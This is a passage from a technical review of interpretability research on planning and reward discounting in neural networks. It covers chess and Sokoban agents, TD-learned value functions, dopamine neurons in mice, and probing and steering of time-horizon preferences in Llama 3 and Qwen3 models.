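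They then steered the network in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering fixed 519 failures but caused 129 new ones.

The steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. In those cases, there was no earlier solution in the logit lens output for it to uncover. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network play more boldly would help with many of them anyway. The 71.7% figure is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it may overstate how many are due to that preference alone.

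The network is trained to match the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of it went to the correct move, so the safer moves don't match the training target in these positions. The network's separate estimate of the chance of winning also favoured the position after the correct move in 97.0% of cases. The network seems to have learned the override in ordinary positions and applied it where it doesn't fit.

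A planning mechanism can therefore be active without determining the action. Predicting Leela's move from its look-ahead would have given the wrong answer in all 8,648 puzzles. It would also be wrong to conclude that Leela can't look two turns ahead because it missed a checkmate at that distance. A short-sighted choice thus gives a verifier poor evidence of a short planning depth. A small change to the network, such as steering one layer, may be enough to make it act on the longer plan.

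### A plan laid out on the board

Leela learned to imitate the output of planning, in the form of results from an explicit search. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, with no examples of planning to imitate, no search procedure and no built-in model of how the game works.

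In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. After training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

The agent's network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each run is called a *tick*. The network keeps its hidden states from one move to the next and arranges them in a grid that matches the board. This allowed Bush and colleagues to look for a plan square by square. They trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square:

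- whether the agent will step onto it later in the level, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off it later in the level, and in which direction

The probe's labels come from recording how the rest of the level is played. A probe that read only the hidden state at a single square did far better than one that read the same square of the visible board. The predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, and within the first few moves this map often shows connected routes from boxes to targets.

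The agent seems to represent where boxes will go rather than a timed list of actions. The researchers also trained probes to predict the agent's action at each step up to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes that saw just the board.

The arrows appear gradually. Some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several can grow at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and made the level impossible. Over the next few ticks, the agent replaced this route with a longer one that worked.

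To test whether the agent uses the map, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden states along the short route and its vector for an arrow at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the agent's path and 80.6% of the time for a box's path. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

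Extra computation before acting improves the agent's plan. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks, and the agent solved more levels. This benefit appeared at about the same time in training as the two kinds of arrow.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar behaviour in a network of the same design. Six extra thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In levels where placing the first box too soon can block the rest, the agent without these extra steps pushed that box onto its target about four steps too early. The agent also sometimes walked in circles before a push it couldn't undo, which gave it more time to think. Its decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

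In that study, a probe for box movements could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. This is much further ahead than in the chess or rhyme experiments, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because a single route in Sokoban can account for many steps and no opponent interferes with it.

### How the network extends a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a network builds its routes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers found that many channels correspond to a direction of movement. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means the agent will push a box right from there. The researchers could therefore read the plan from the channels without training a probe.

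Researchers identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The network updates each square from its neighbours using small grids of weights called *kernels*. Some kernels start a route next to a box or a target. Others extend the route one square at a time, forward from the box or backward from the target. Kernels that extend a route straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn it, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

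Walls produce negative values. When a route runs into a wall, the same kernels spread the negative value back along the route and erase its last few squares, so another route can develop. The researchers tested this by making the negative values positive, which prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in the channels for more distant moves.

If two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. A separate set of channels stores moves roughly 10 to 50 steps away and isn't part of this competition, so the network can plan for one box to cross a square now and another to cross it later in a different direction.

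The mechanism also explains one limit on planning depth. The network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because the values faded as a route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25, but larger increases could make the plan unstable.

Changing the channels was also a more reliable way to redirect the agent than using the probes from 2024:

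| What the researchers tried to redirect | Probe, average over directions | Probe, any direction that works | Plan channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box | 49.3% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| The agent | 7.1% | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because both count a success if the agent takes any of the alternative directions. The agent's own channels score lower partly because they matter only when it isn't pushing a box. The probe's 7.1% for the agent is far below Bush and colleagues' 98.8%, but they used specially designed levels and changed several squares along a route. The 2024 study changed single squares in difficult standard levels, where the rest of the plan could contradict the change.

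Researchers disagree about whether this counts as search. Bush and colleagues think the agent evaluates its plans, because it abandons routes that won't work. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. It found no representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. The kernels suggest an answer between the two. The network develops competing routes and removes bad ones, but it chooses between them by the strength of their activations, which isn't the same as expected reward.

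The 2025 study found the same main structures in four more networks that the researchers had trained separately. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in a more ordinary type of network. But the design studied most closely is unusually easy to read, because its hidden states form a grid that matches the board. Language models have no such grid, which may partly explain why Arghal and colleagues' decoder for a language model's route through a maze lost accuracy after a few moves.

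### Planning depth when the discount factor is known

All these experiments measure planning depth within a single game. The researchers already knew what the agent was rewarded for and how steeply training discounted later rewards, so they did not have to discover either. Bush and colleagues' agent received 10 points for finishing a level, gained 1 point when a box moved onto a target, lost 1 point when a box moved off one, and lost 0.01 points per step. They trained it with a discount factor of γ = 0.97, which gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 22% of its weight.

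The map of arrows doesn't reveal that number, because the shortest safe way to push a box is often also best under γ = 0.99.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested more directly whether the plan channels in their network reflect the penalty for a longer route. The network lost 0.1 points per step, so if the channels tracked expected reward, their values should have been weaker along longer routes. The researchers set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and placed both in the network's hidden state, leaving two squares of each to complete. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

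The network normally takes short routes because, at the speed its kernels extend a route, short ones are usually complete first. A researcher might mistake this preference for discounting or for a response to the penalty for each step. The plan channels contain no measure of delay that could be converted into a discount factor.

The probes can't reveal the time scope of a network's goals either, because they cover only the current game. For example, Bush and colleagues' label "never" means "not again in this level", and a level ends after at most about 120 steps.

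## Value functions inside agents and language models

The Sokoban network's plan doesn't contain a discount factor (γ), but many reinforcement learning agents have a *value output*, a number that estimates the discounted future reward from the present state. Training builds γ into this number, so it is the most direct place to look for γ. Neuroscientists have measured something similar in single neurons in mice. Language models usually have no value output, and the value-like signals researchers have found in them are harder to interpret.

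### How an agent learns a value

Many agents learn values by *temporal-difference (TD) learning*. After each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent adds the reward r to its discounted estimate for the new state. It then moves its estimate for the old state part of the way towards that total:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*, which is positive when events turn out better than the old estimate and negative when they turn out worse.

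Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and gets a reward of 1 on its last move. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let every value start at 0. On the first walk, the TD error at the last state is 1, so that state's value rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the second-to-last state has an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its value rises to 0.225. After many walks the errors shrink to zero, and the values settle at 1 for the last state, 0.9 for the one before it, 0.81 for the one before that, and so on.

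The agent never measures a delay. It only compares neighbouring states, but each step back from the reward multiplies the value by γ again. The finished values therefore record the discount factor, and they look different from hyperbolic ones:

| Delay of a reward of 1 | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential value, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Hyperbolic value, matched at 1 step | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

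### Fitting a discount factor to values

Taking logarithms turns exponential discounting into a straight line. For a certain reward of size R after t steps,

ln V = ln R + t ln γ

The slope is ln γ, or about −0.105 for γ = 0.9. Hyperbolic values do not form a straight line, because each further step reduces them by a smaller proportion. In the table, the first step multiplies the hyperbolic value by 0.90, while each step between delays 4 and 8 multiplies it by about 0.935 on average.

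A researcher who wanted to read γ from a value output could proceed as follows:

1. Build situations that differ only in how long the agent must wait for one reward.
2. Establish the reward's size, the probability that it arrives, and the number of steps it takes to arrive given how the agent actually behaves.
3. Record the value output in each situation, and subtract the output from a matching situation without the reward.
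4. Divide each result by the reward's size times its probability, and plot the logarithm against the delay.
5. Fit a straight line and convert its slope to γ. A clear bend means that a single exponential doesn't describe the values.
6. Repeat with a reward twice as large. The values should double and the slope should stay the same.

Mistakes in the second step go directly into the answer. These are the estimates for an agent whose true γ is 0.9:

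| What the researcher overlooks | Estimated γ |
|---|---|
| The reward at 8 steps is 2, not 1 (estimate from that delay alone) | 0.98 |
| The agent takes twice as many steps as assumed | 0.81 |
| Each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode without the reward | 0.86 |
| The recorded signal follows the square root of value | 0.95 |

The last mistake is unlikely with a real value output but a serious risk with a signal found in hidden states. It would make an effective horizon of 10 steps look like one of about 19. Doubling the reward would reveal the mistake, because the signal would rise by only 41%.

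Skipping the subtraction in the third step can make an exponential agent look hyperbolic. If other rewards add a constant 0.2 to every value in the table's first row, the apparent discount factor rises from about 0.92 between delays 1 and 2 to about 0.93 between delays 4 and 8.

Unfinished training has the opposite effect. In the corridor, information about the reward moves back one state per walk, so after eight walks the state at delay 8 still has a value of exactly 0. The agent then looks much more short-sighted than its γ implies.

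Risk is harder to deal with because, as Fedus and colleagues showed, a constant risk of dying has the same effect on values as exponential discounting. A researcher therefore can't tell from a value output whether the agent discounts later rewards or might die before collecting them without knowing the risk it was trained under.

The developers of an agent with an ordinary value output can look up its discount factor, γ, in the training code. The fit is useful for outsiders who don't have the code, or for testing a reading method on a network whose γ is known.

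### Ten discount factors in one network

An agent can have more than one discount factor γ. Fedus and colleagues built a game-playing network whose early layers feed ten small output layers, or *heads*. Each head learns action values by the usual TD method but with its own γ, up to 0.99.

They wanted an agent that discounts hyperbolically, which TD learning can't do directly because its update multiplies by the same γ at every step. But a mixture of exponential curves can produce a hyperbolic one. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight of a reward after t steps is

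∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1+t)

This gives 1/2 after one step, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. Other weightings of the exponential curves give steeper or shallower hyperbolas. Ten heads can only approximate the integral, and the approximation is worst for distant rewards, because the largest γ is below 1.

The researchers first tested the idea in Pathworld, an environment where an agent chooses among paths. Path number i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i, so longer paths give larger rewards but less reward per step. Each episode has a hidden level of risk. The combined heads estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor tested.

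The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong standard agent, in 14 of 19 Atari games. But another version that learned all ten sets of values and acted on only one did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning about several horizons, which gave the shared layers more to learn from, and not from choosing actions hyperbolically.

In this second version, nine heads contain accurate values with clear discount factors, but the agent doesn't use any of them to choose actions. Many other agents choose actions with a separate output and use their value output only during training. So a verifier who finds a value signal with a low γ still has to show that changing the signal changes what the agent does.

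### Discount factors of single dopamine neurons

Neuroscientists have done this kind of fit on living brains. Midbrain dopamine neurons fire more when an animal's prospects turn out better than expected and less when they are worse, much like a TD error. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) asked whether all these neurons use the same discount factor.

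Researchers trained eight mice to associate four odours with a drop of water that came 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds later, depending on the odour. The mice began licking later when the odour predicted a longer wait, which showed that they had learned the delays. A green screen announced each trial 1.25 seconds before the odour, so that the neurons' response to the odour would reflect its value and not surprise at the start of a trial.

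When the odour arrives, the mouse has received no water and, in the model, had no specific expectation just before. The TD error then reduces to the discounted value of the coming water, so the size of the neuron's response to each odour serves as the value output in the procedure above. The researchers knew the size and timing of every reward because they had set them.

When 50 neurons were fitted one by one, an exponential curve fitted their responses better than a hyperbolic one. The discount factors varied widely, with a mean of 0.56 per second and a standard deviation of 0.21. A reward delayed by 3.75 seconds keeps about 38% of its weight in a neuron one standard deviation above the mean and about 2% in a neuron one standard deviation below it.

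An earlier study concluded that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically. According to Masset and colleagues, that study used unannounced rewards as its measurement at zero delay. Neurons respond very strongly to a surprise, so this one badly matched measurement would have raised the start of the curve and made the fitted shape look hyperbolic.

Together, neurons with different discount factors can also distinguish a small reward soon from a large reward later, which no single neuron can do. The researchers used the fitted discount factors to recover, from the neurons' responses, approximately when the mouse expected its water. The method failed when they shuffled which response belonged to which neuron.

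In a second task, the mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received water at its end. As the reward approached, some neurons increased their firing, some decreased it, and some did both in turn. A model in which the neurons share one value function but have different discount factors (γ) reproduced these patterns. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the estimates of γ from the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the discount factor is partly a stable property of the neuron.

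The neurons' discount factors didn't correlate with how steeply the mice seemed to discount, judging by their licking. Masset and colleagues suggest that hyperbolic behaviour could arise when the brain combines many neurons that each discount exponentially, as in the ten-headed network, but how it would combine them is an open question. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* reports an extreme case in monkeys. One presumed dopamine neuron had a fitted γ of 0.66, and another had a fitted γ of 0, which means the second neuron tracked only the immediate reward, not that the whole animal was myopic.

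There is also a way to read γ from the mechanism that computes the error. If the value stays constant at V and no reward arrives, the TD error is

γV − V = −(1−γ)V

With γ = 0.9, a steady value of 1 gives a steady error of −0.1. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers stimulated cells that feed into dopamine neurons. During long stimulation, the dopamine response settled below zero, and stronger stimulation pushed it lower. The researchers derived γ by comparing the positive and negative parts of the response. The same approach could work on an artificial network, but only if researchers had already found where the network computes a TD error.

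### TD-like features in Llama 3

A language model is trained to predict text, which doesn't require a value output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find value signals in one anyway. They studied Llama 3 70B, an open model now far behind the best ones, while it learned simple tasks by trial and error within a single prompt.

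In the first task, the model chose left or right twice. The first choice led to one of two states, and only the second could bring a reward. The model played 30 rounds in each of 100 experiments, with random moves in the first seven rounds. It did better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed at about chance.

The researchers compared the model's choices with those of simulated learners. A Q-learning agent that takes future rewards into account fitted the model's choices better than one that considers only immediate rewards (γ = 0), scoring 2,729 against 2,864 on a measure where lower is better. The comparison assumes that the model values the points as stated, since a γ = 0 agent with suitably chosen rewards could match any choices.

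It is also hard to estimate the size of γ from this task. The first move earns no reward, so its value is γ times the best reward that can follow it, and the two possible first moves rank in the same order for every γ above 0. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.99 only widens the gap between their values, which affects how often a noisy agent picks the worse move. Changing the amount of noise would have much the same effect.

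The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that rose and fell with the simulated agent's TD errors. The best match, in the 34th of the model's 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when the model reached an unexpected state or received an unexpected reward.

Setting this one feature to zero made the model perform worse and behave less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make its behavior less like a Q-learner's. Holding the TD-like feature at a strongly negative value made features in later layers match the simulated action values and TD errors less closely. The feature therefore contributes to how the model learns the task, although its correlation of 0.58 with the TD error leaves about two-thirds of its variation unexplained.

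In the second task, the model read the moves of 50 Q-learning agents on a 5 × 5 grid and predicted what they would do next. It predicted better when the prompt showed the agents' true rewards than when it showed random ones. Demircan and colleagues again found features that tracked action values and TD errors. Switching off four TD-like features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75, made the predictions clearly worse, while switching off control features made little difference.

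The values in this second task belong to the grid agents. Representing them helps Llama 3 predict another agent's moves, whether or not the model gives any weight to reaching the goal.

In a third task, which had no rewards, the model read a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. Some features again correlated with the error signals of TD learning, this time for predicting which points the walk would visit. A model can therefore use a TD-like signal to predict a sequence even when there is no reward.

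### The "reward subsystem"

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) define the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model will end up with a correct one. They trained a small two-layer network as a probe to predict this probability from the hidden state at one layer. They trained it with temporal-difference (TD) updates from one token to the next, using a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

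They use *neuron* to mean one of the numbers in a hidden state. They ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well with less than 1% of the neurons as with all of them, across several open models and across mathematics, coding, science questions and instruction-following. They call the remaining neurons "value neurons".

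The predictions were moderately good. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, the probe ranked the first higher 67% of the time on average, before the model had written anything. Guessing gives 50%, and ranking by question length gave 62%. On the smallest model, question length beat the probe. The researchers also chose the best level of pruning for their own method. After the model had finished its answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

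They then set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero in Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve math problems. The unmodified model scored 75.2% on the MATH500 test.

| Layer changed | Value neurons | Random neurons | Neurons picked by a standard pruning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
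| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The random neurons made almost no difference, so the value neurons matter for solving these problems. To check whether they concern reward specifically, the researchers repeated the test in layer 2 with other tasks. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points.

This comparison is inconclusive because reasoning tasks need long answers and factual questions usually need short ones. If the damage caused occasional slips, they would accumulate over a long solution. The intervention also did the least harm to mathematics in layer 2. The near-total failure in layer 5 could mean that the model lost a general ability, and the study doesn't report factual recall for that layer.

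Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou describe the interventions as preliminary, not conclusive, causal evidence. Probes trained on different sets of answers might pick different neurons. Some of the chosen neurons might also have unusually large activity, which would make removing them harmful whatever they represent. However, when the researchers removed several known kinds of influential neuron for comparison, the most damaging kind cut the layer-2 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. They haven't tested models above 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear right answer.

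The study also describes "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success. To measure these changes, the researchers had the model complete its answer many times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it succeeded. A paragraph that raises the success rate from 30% to 80% has a temporal-difference (TD) error of about +0.5. They trained another probe to predict these errors from the hidden states, using only paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than about 30 percentage points. In a test of this cutoff on one model, the correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged only 0.28 across layers.

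The predictions were still useful. A program generated four candidates for each next step and kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random.

### The researcher's discount factor

The value probe in this study has a discount factor of 0.99999, which gives it an effective horizon of 100,000 tokens. The researchers chose this factor when training the probe, and a different choice would have changed the probe's readings without changing the language model.

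If the model is certain to succeed n tokens from now, a well-trained probe reads γⁿ:

| γ chosen for the probe | Success 100 tokens away | Success 300 tokens away | Success 16,000 tokens away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.74 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.99999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

With γ = 0.99, the readings fall exactly on a straight line on a log scale, and the fitting procedure would return 0.99. That would be a correct measurement of the probe, but it would not show whether the model gives a success 300 tokens away 5% of the weight of an immediate one, full weight, or none.

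The model only has to supply information about how likely it is to succeed and how much it still has to write. A probe can combine the two using any discount factor γ. Comparing probes to see which γ gives the most accurate predictions wouldn't reveal the model's own discount factor either, because each probe has a different target. The comparison would only show which target is easiest to predict from the hidden states.

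In the mouse experiment, the researchers estimated γ by fitting a curve to the neurons' responses to odours. When a probe is trained with TD, researchers choose γ before training begins. Demircan and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3 with simulated agents is closer to the probe case, since the TD errors they looked for came from a Q-learning model with its own discount factor.

To measure a language model's discounting, researchers would have to find a value signal without building a discount into the search. For instance, they could look for a signal that rises with the size of a reward while the delay stays fixed, then vary the delay. They could also start from the model's answers to questions about sooner and later rewards, but the search would then depend on the model's stated preferences.

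### Predicting success and wanting it

Even a value signal with its own discount factor might be only a forecast. A model can predict that it will solve a problem the way it can predict how a story will end. Predicting whether it will succeed helps it choose the next word, because a solution that is going well reads differently from one about to fail.

One result of the reward subsystem study fits this reading. The researchers trained value probes on the original Qwen-2.5-7B, before any reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and on two models derived from it. They then compared the original's top 1% of neurons with each derived model's. About 28% of the neurons in either set were in both, compared with 0.5% for random selections. Much of the signal therefore existed before this training rewarded the model for correct answers.

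The zeroing experiments don't show that the model has success as a goal either, because a model that can no longer do mathematics will score badly whatever its goals. In the search experiment, the researchers' program, not the model, used the probe's predictions to choose among candidates the model supplied.

Better evidence would come from a choice the model makes. Suppose it can attempt either of two problems that it solves about equally well. Researchers could raise the value signal for one problem without changing anything else the model represents about it. If the model then chose that problem more often, and still solved both as well as before, the signal would influence its choice and not just its competence. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou suggest steering these neurons as a natural next step.

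The experiment would also need a reward that the model could pursue at different delays. Their probe measures only whether the current answer is correct, so even a perfect reading would not cover outcomes after the answer ends.

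## Short-term and long-term preferences in language model activations

Psychologists and economists measure how steeply people discount future rewards by offering them a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Researchers now give language models these *intertemporal choices* and can compare a model's answers with its hidden states while it chooses. Unlike the probes for success described above, these questions involve rewards at different delays.

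### From choices to a discount rate

One standard test, the Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire, has 27 questions, such as whether to take $31 today or $85 in 7 days. On the hyperbolic curve described earlier, a sum A that arrives in t days is worth A/(1 + kt) today. The two options are worth the same when 85/(1 + 7k) = 31, which gives k ≈ 0.25 per day. Someone who takes the $31 instead of waiting discounts more steeply than this. The other questions have different break-even values of k, and a person's estimated k is the value that fits the most answers.

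A reward loses half its value after 1/k days, when kt = 1. In the original study, the people without a drug addiction had a k of about 0.013, so $100 arriving in about 77 days was worth $50 to them. With k = 0.005, halving takes 200 days.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to several language models. They also asked two Qwen3 models to answer in the role of a heroin patient, because the original study had compared heroin patients with other people.

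| Respondent | k per day | Days until a reward loses half its value | Answers that fit this k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 | 94% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin patient | 0.0041 | 244 | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 | 93% |

A Claude model and a Gemini model also had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016. When given no role, the models had rates 5 to 8 times lower than the human controls'. Qwen3-4B in the role of a patient had a rate 3 times lower.

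The questionnaire may make the models look more patient than they are. In a second test, the researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay from each question and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point at which the model switched to waiting. Qwen3-4B switched on 26 of the 27 questions. Its median k was now 0.018, which is higher than the human figure and means steeper discounting.

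No single discount rate describes choices like the ones Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B made here. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning first, it switched its choice on only 10 questions. It preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which implies a discount rate, k, above 2.7 per day. At that rate, a reward loses half its value in about nine hours. In the role of a patient, it gave nearly the same reasons for taking $47 today when the alternative was $925 as when it was $924, yet it chose to wait for the $925. Qwen3-8B, in the same role, waited 117 days for a sum no larger than the one it could have had immediately.

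### Where Qwen3-4B represents time horizons

To find out where such preferences arise, Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of the model that answers without reasoning first. It has 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. They used five methods:

- a probe that classified answers as short-term or long-term
- a gradient-based estimate of how much each component affected choices between two such answers
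- the same kind of estimate for choices between investments with stated sums and delays
- activation patching on 71 pairs of these investment prompts
- activation patching on 160 pairs of goals, such as cooking dinner and becoming a top chef, which the model had to label as short-term or long-term

The first four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. The fifth found influential attention steps in the same range, but also influential processing steps in layers 8 to 11. Layers 17 to 35 make up more than half the network, so agreement on that range isn't very informative by itself.

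All four methods other than the probe identified the attention step in layer 24, which makes it a more precise point of agreement. In the investment experiment, replacing this step's output with its output from the other prompt removed about 56% of the difference between the two runs. No other attention or processing step had as large an effect.

This region also carries information about things other than time. In layers 19 to 31, another probe could tell with 93 to 95% accuracy whether a chain of mathematical reasoning contained earlier errors. The location may be harder to pin down in larger models. Across nine Qwen3 models, attention had its strongest effect about 60 to 70% of the way through the network, but patching the best attention step restored around 90% of the original preference in the smallest models and only 20 to 30% in those with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

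The probe's accuracy peaked at 99.2% in layer 26, compared with about 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels. They trained it on questions without explicit time words, such as what an organisation should focus on, with the answers "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". The probe still scored above 95% on questions that mentioned dates and deadlines.

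The researchers supplied the answer in each of these examples, so the model didn't choose it. The probe therefore shows that the model distinguishes long-term answers from short-term ones, but not that it prefers either. Accuracy was already about 80% in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so wording probably explains much of the result.

### From a range of horizons to a binary choice

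The investment prompts came closer to testing a preference. In a typical prompt, the model acts as the head of a household and chooses between $20,000 in 6 months and $500,000 in 10 years. The prompt may also include a time horizon and an instruction to choose the option with the greatest benefit within that time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded hidden states for 4,588 such prompts, with horizons from one second to five centuries. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The hidden states formed clusters in order of horizon, but short horizons lay at one end at some tokens in the prompt and at the opposite end at others.

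The ordering of the hidden states by time horizon settled at the marker that closes the user's turn, where states that led to a short-term choice still overlapped with those that led to a long-term one. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant" that introduces the reply, the states had split into two groups according to the option the model went on to choose. Changes in the attention outputs over these tokens suggest that attention converts the horizon into a choice. Some of the ordering survived within each group, so the model retained some information about the exact horizon.

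### Missing the deadline

A model with such a detailed representation of time might still use it badly. The researchers offered the model $20,000 in 6 months or a larger sum in 10 years, and set a horizon of one, two or five years. Only the smaller sum would arrive within any of these horizons, but the model chose the larger sum 47 to 53% of the time.

The model was mostly choosing whichever option came first, which is why these figures look like random guessing. When the researchers swapped the options, it chose the same option in only 0 to 6% of cases. Making the later reward five times larger had almost no effect. With no stated horizon, by contrast, the model chose the 10-year option 96% of the time, and the order hardly mattered. It therefore has a stable preference for the long-term option in this task, but in the middle range the horizon it represents doesn't determine its choice.

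Most small open models also failed this test, while the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of GPT-5.4 made the right choice 95 to 100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a simple rule that treats anything under 10 years as short-term. Their evidence is that some of these models became sensitive to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years.

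But the larger reward always arrived after 10 years, so a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point. Claude Opus 4.7 also chose the larger reward at least 97% of the time at the longer horizons. Moving that reward to 7 years would show whether these models' choices depend on the delivery date or on a fixed cutoff.

### Steering below the best probing layer

The researchers next added the direction found by the layer-26 probe to the hidden states at different layers. This worked best in layers 19 to 22, four to seven layers below the best probe. At layer 22, the strongest setting raised the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4.

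The researchers also steered the model's answers to 13 open questions, such as how a team should handle a major challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from −10 (short-term) to +10 (long-term). Steering at layer 19 changed the average rating by +2.3 or −5.7, depending on the direction, while steering at layer 26 with the same strength changed it by only +1.0 or −0.1. Layer 26 comes after the attention steps in layers 21 to 24, so steering at layer 26 may be too late to affect much of the decision. Stronger steering made the text incoherent.

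### A direction in Qwen3-32B

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) studied a larger model from the same family, again without written reasoning. Mráz and Shenk used 400 questions that each had a short-term and a long-term answer. For example, one answer about a plan might consider what a team can deliver in the next 30 days, and the other what position it wants in 10 years. They fed both answers to the model, averaged the hidden states over each answer, and subtracted the average for all short-term answers from the average for all long-term ones.

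When used as a probe, this direction classified answers to new questions of the same kind with 96% accuracy. On 300 questions without explicit time words, accuracy fell to 77%. Other linear probes were slightly more accurate on both sets, but the researchers used the simple difference for steering.

They first steered the model's choices between short-term and long-term answers. Without steering, the model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time on new questions with explicit times. Strong steering at layer 44 changed this to 93% in one direction and 34% in the other. A random vector of the same length, at right angles to the steering vector, never moved the rate by more than 5.6 percentage points.

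The next test used money, which the researchers hadn't used to construct the direction. A user is offered one sum now or another after a delay, and asks, "What should I choose?" The researchers varied the sums and used 12 delays from one hour to ten years. For each delay, they estimated the *indifference multiplier*, which is how many times larger the later sum must be before the model switches to it.

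| Steering at layer 40 | Average indifference multiplier | Chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strongly towards the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The average covers delays of very different lengths, so it isn't a discount rate. A hyperbolic discounter with the human k of 0.013 would average about 3.5 over the same delays. The unsteered model's average of 2.67 corresponds to a k of about 0.007, roughly half the human rate, so by this measure the model was only somewhat more patient than people.

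The effect again appears to be specific to the steering vector. In every layer tested, the multiplier was 4.6 to 14.5 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering. With random vectors as a control, the ratio of the multipliers for the two signs ranged from 0.4 to 1.7, so reversing the vector had no consistent effect.

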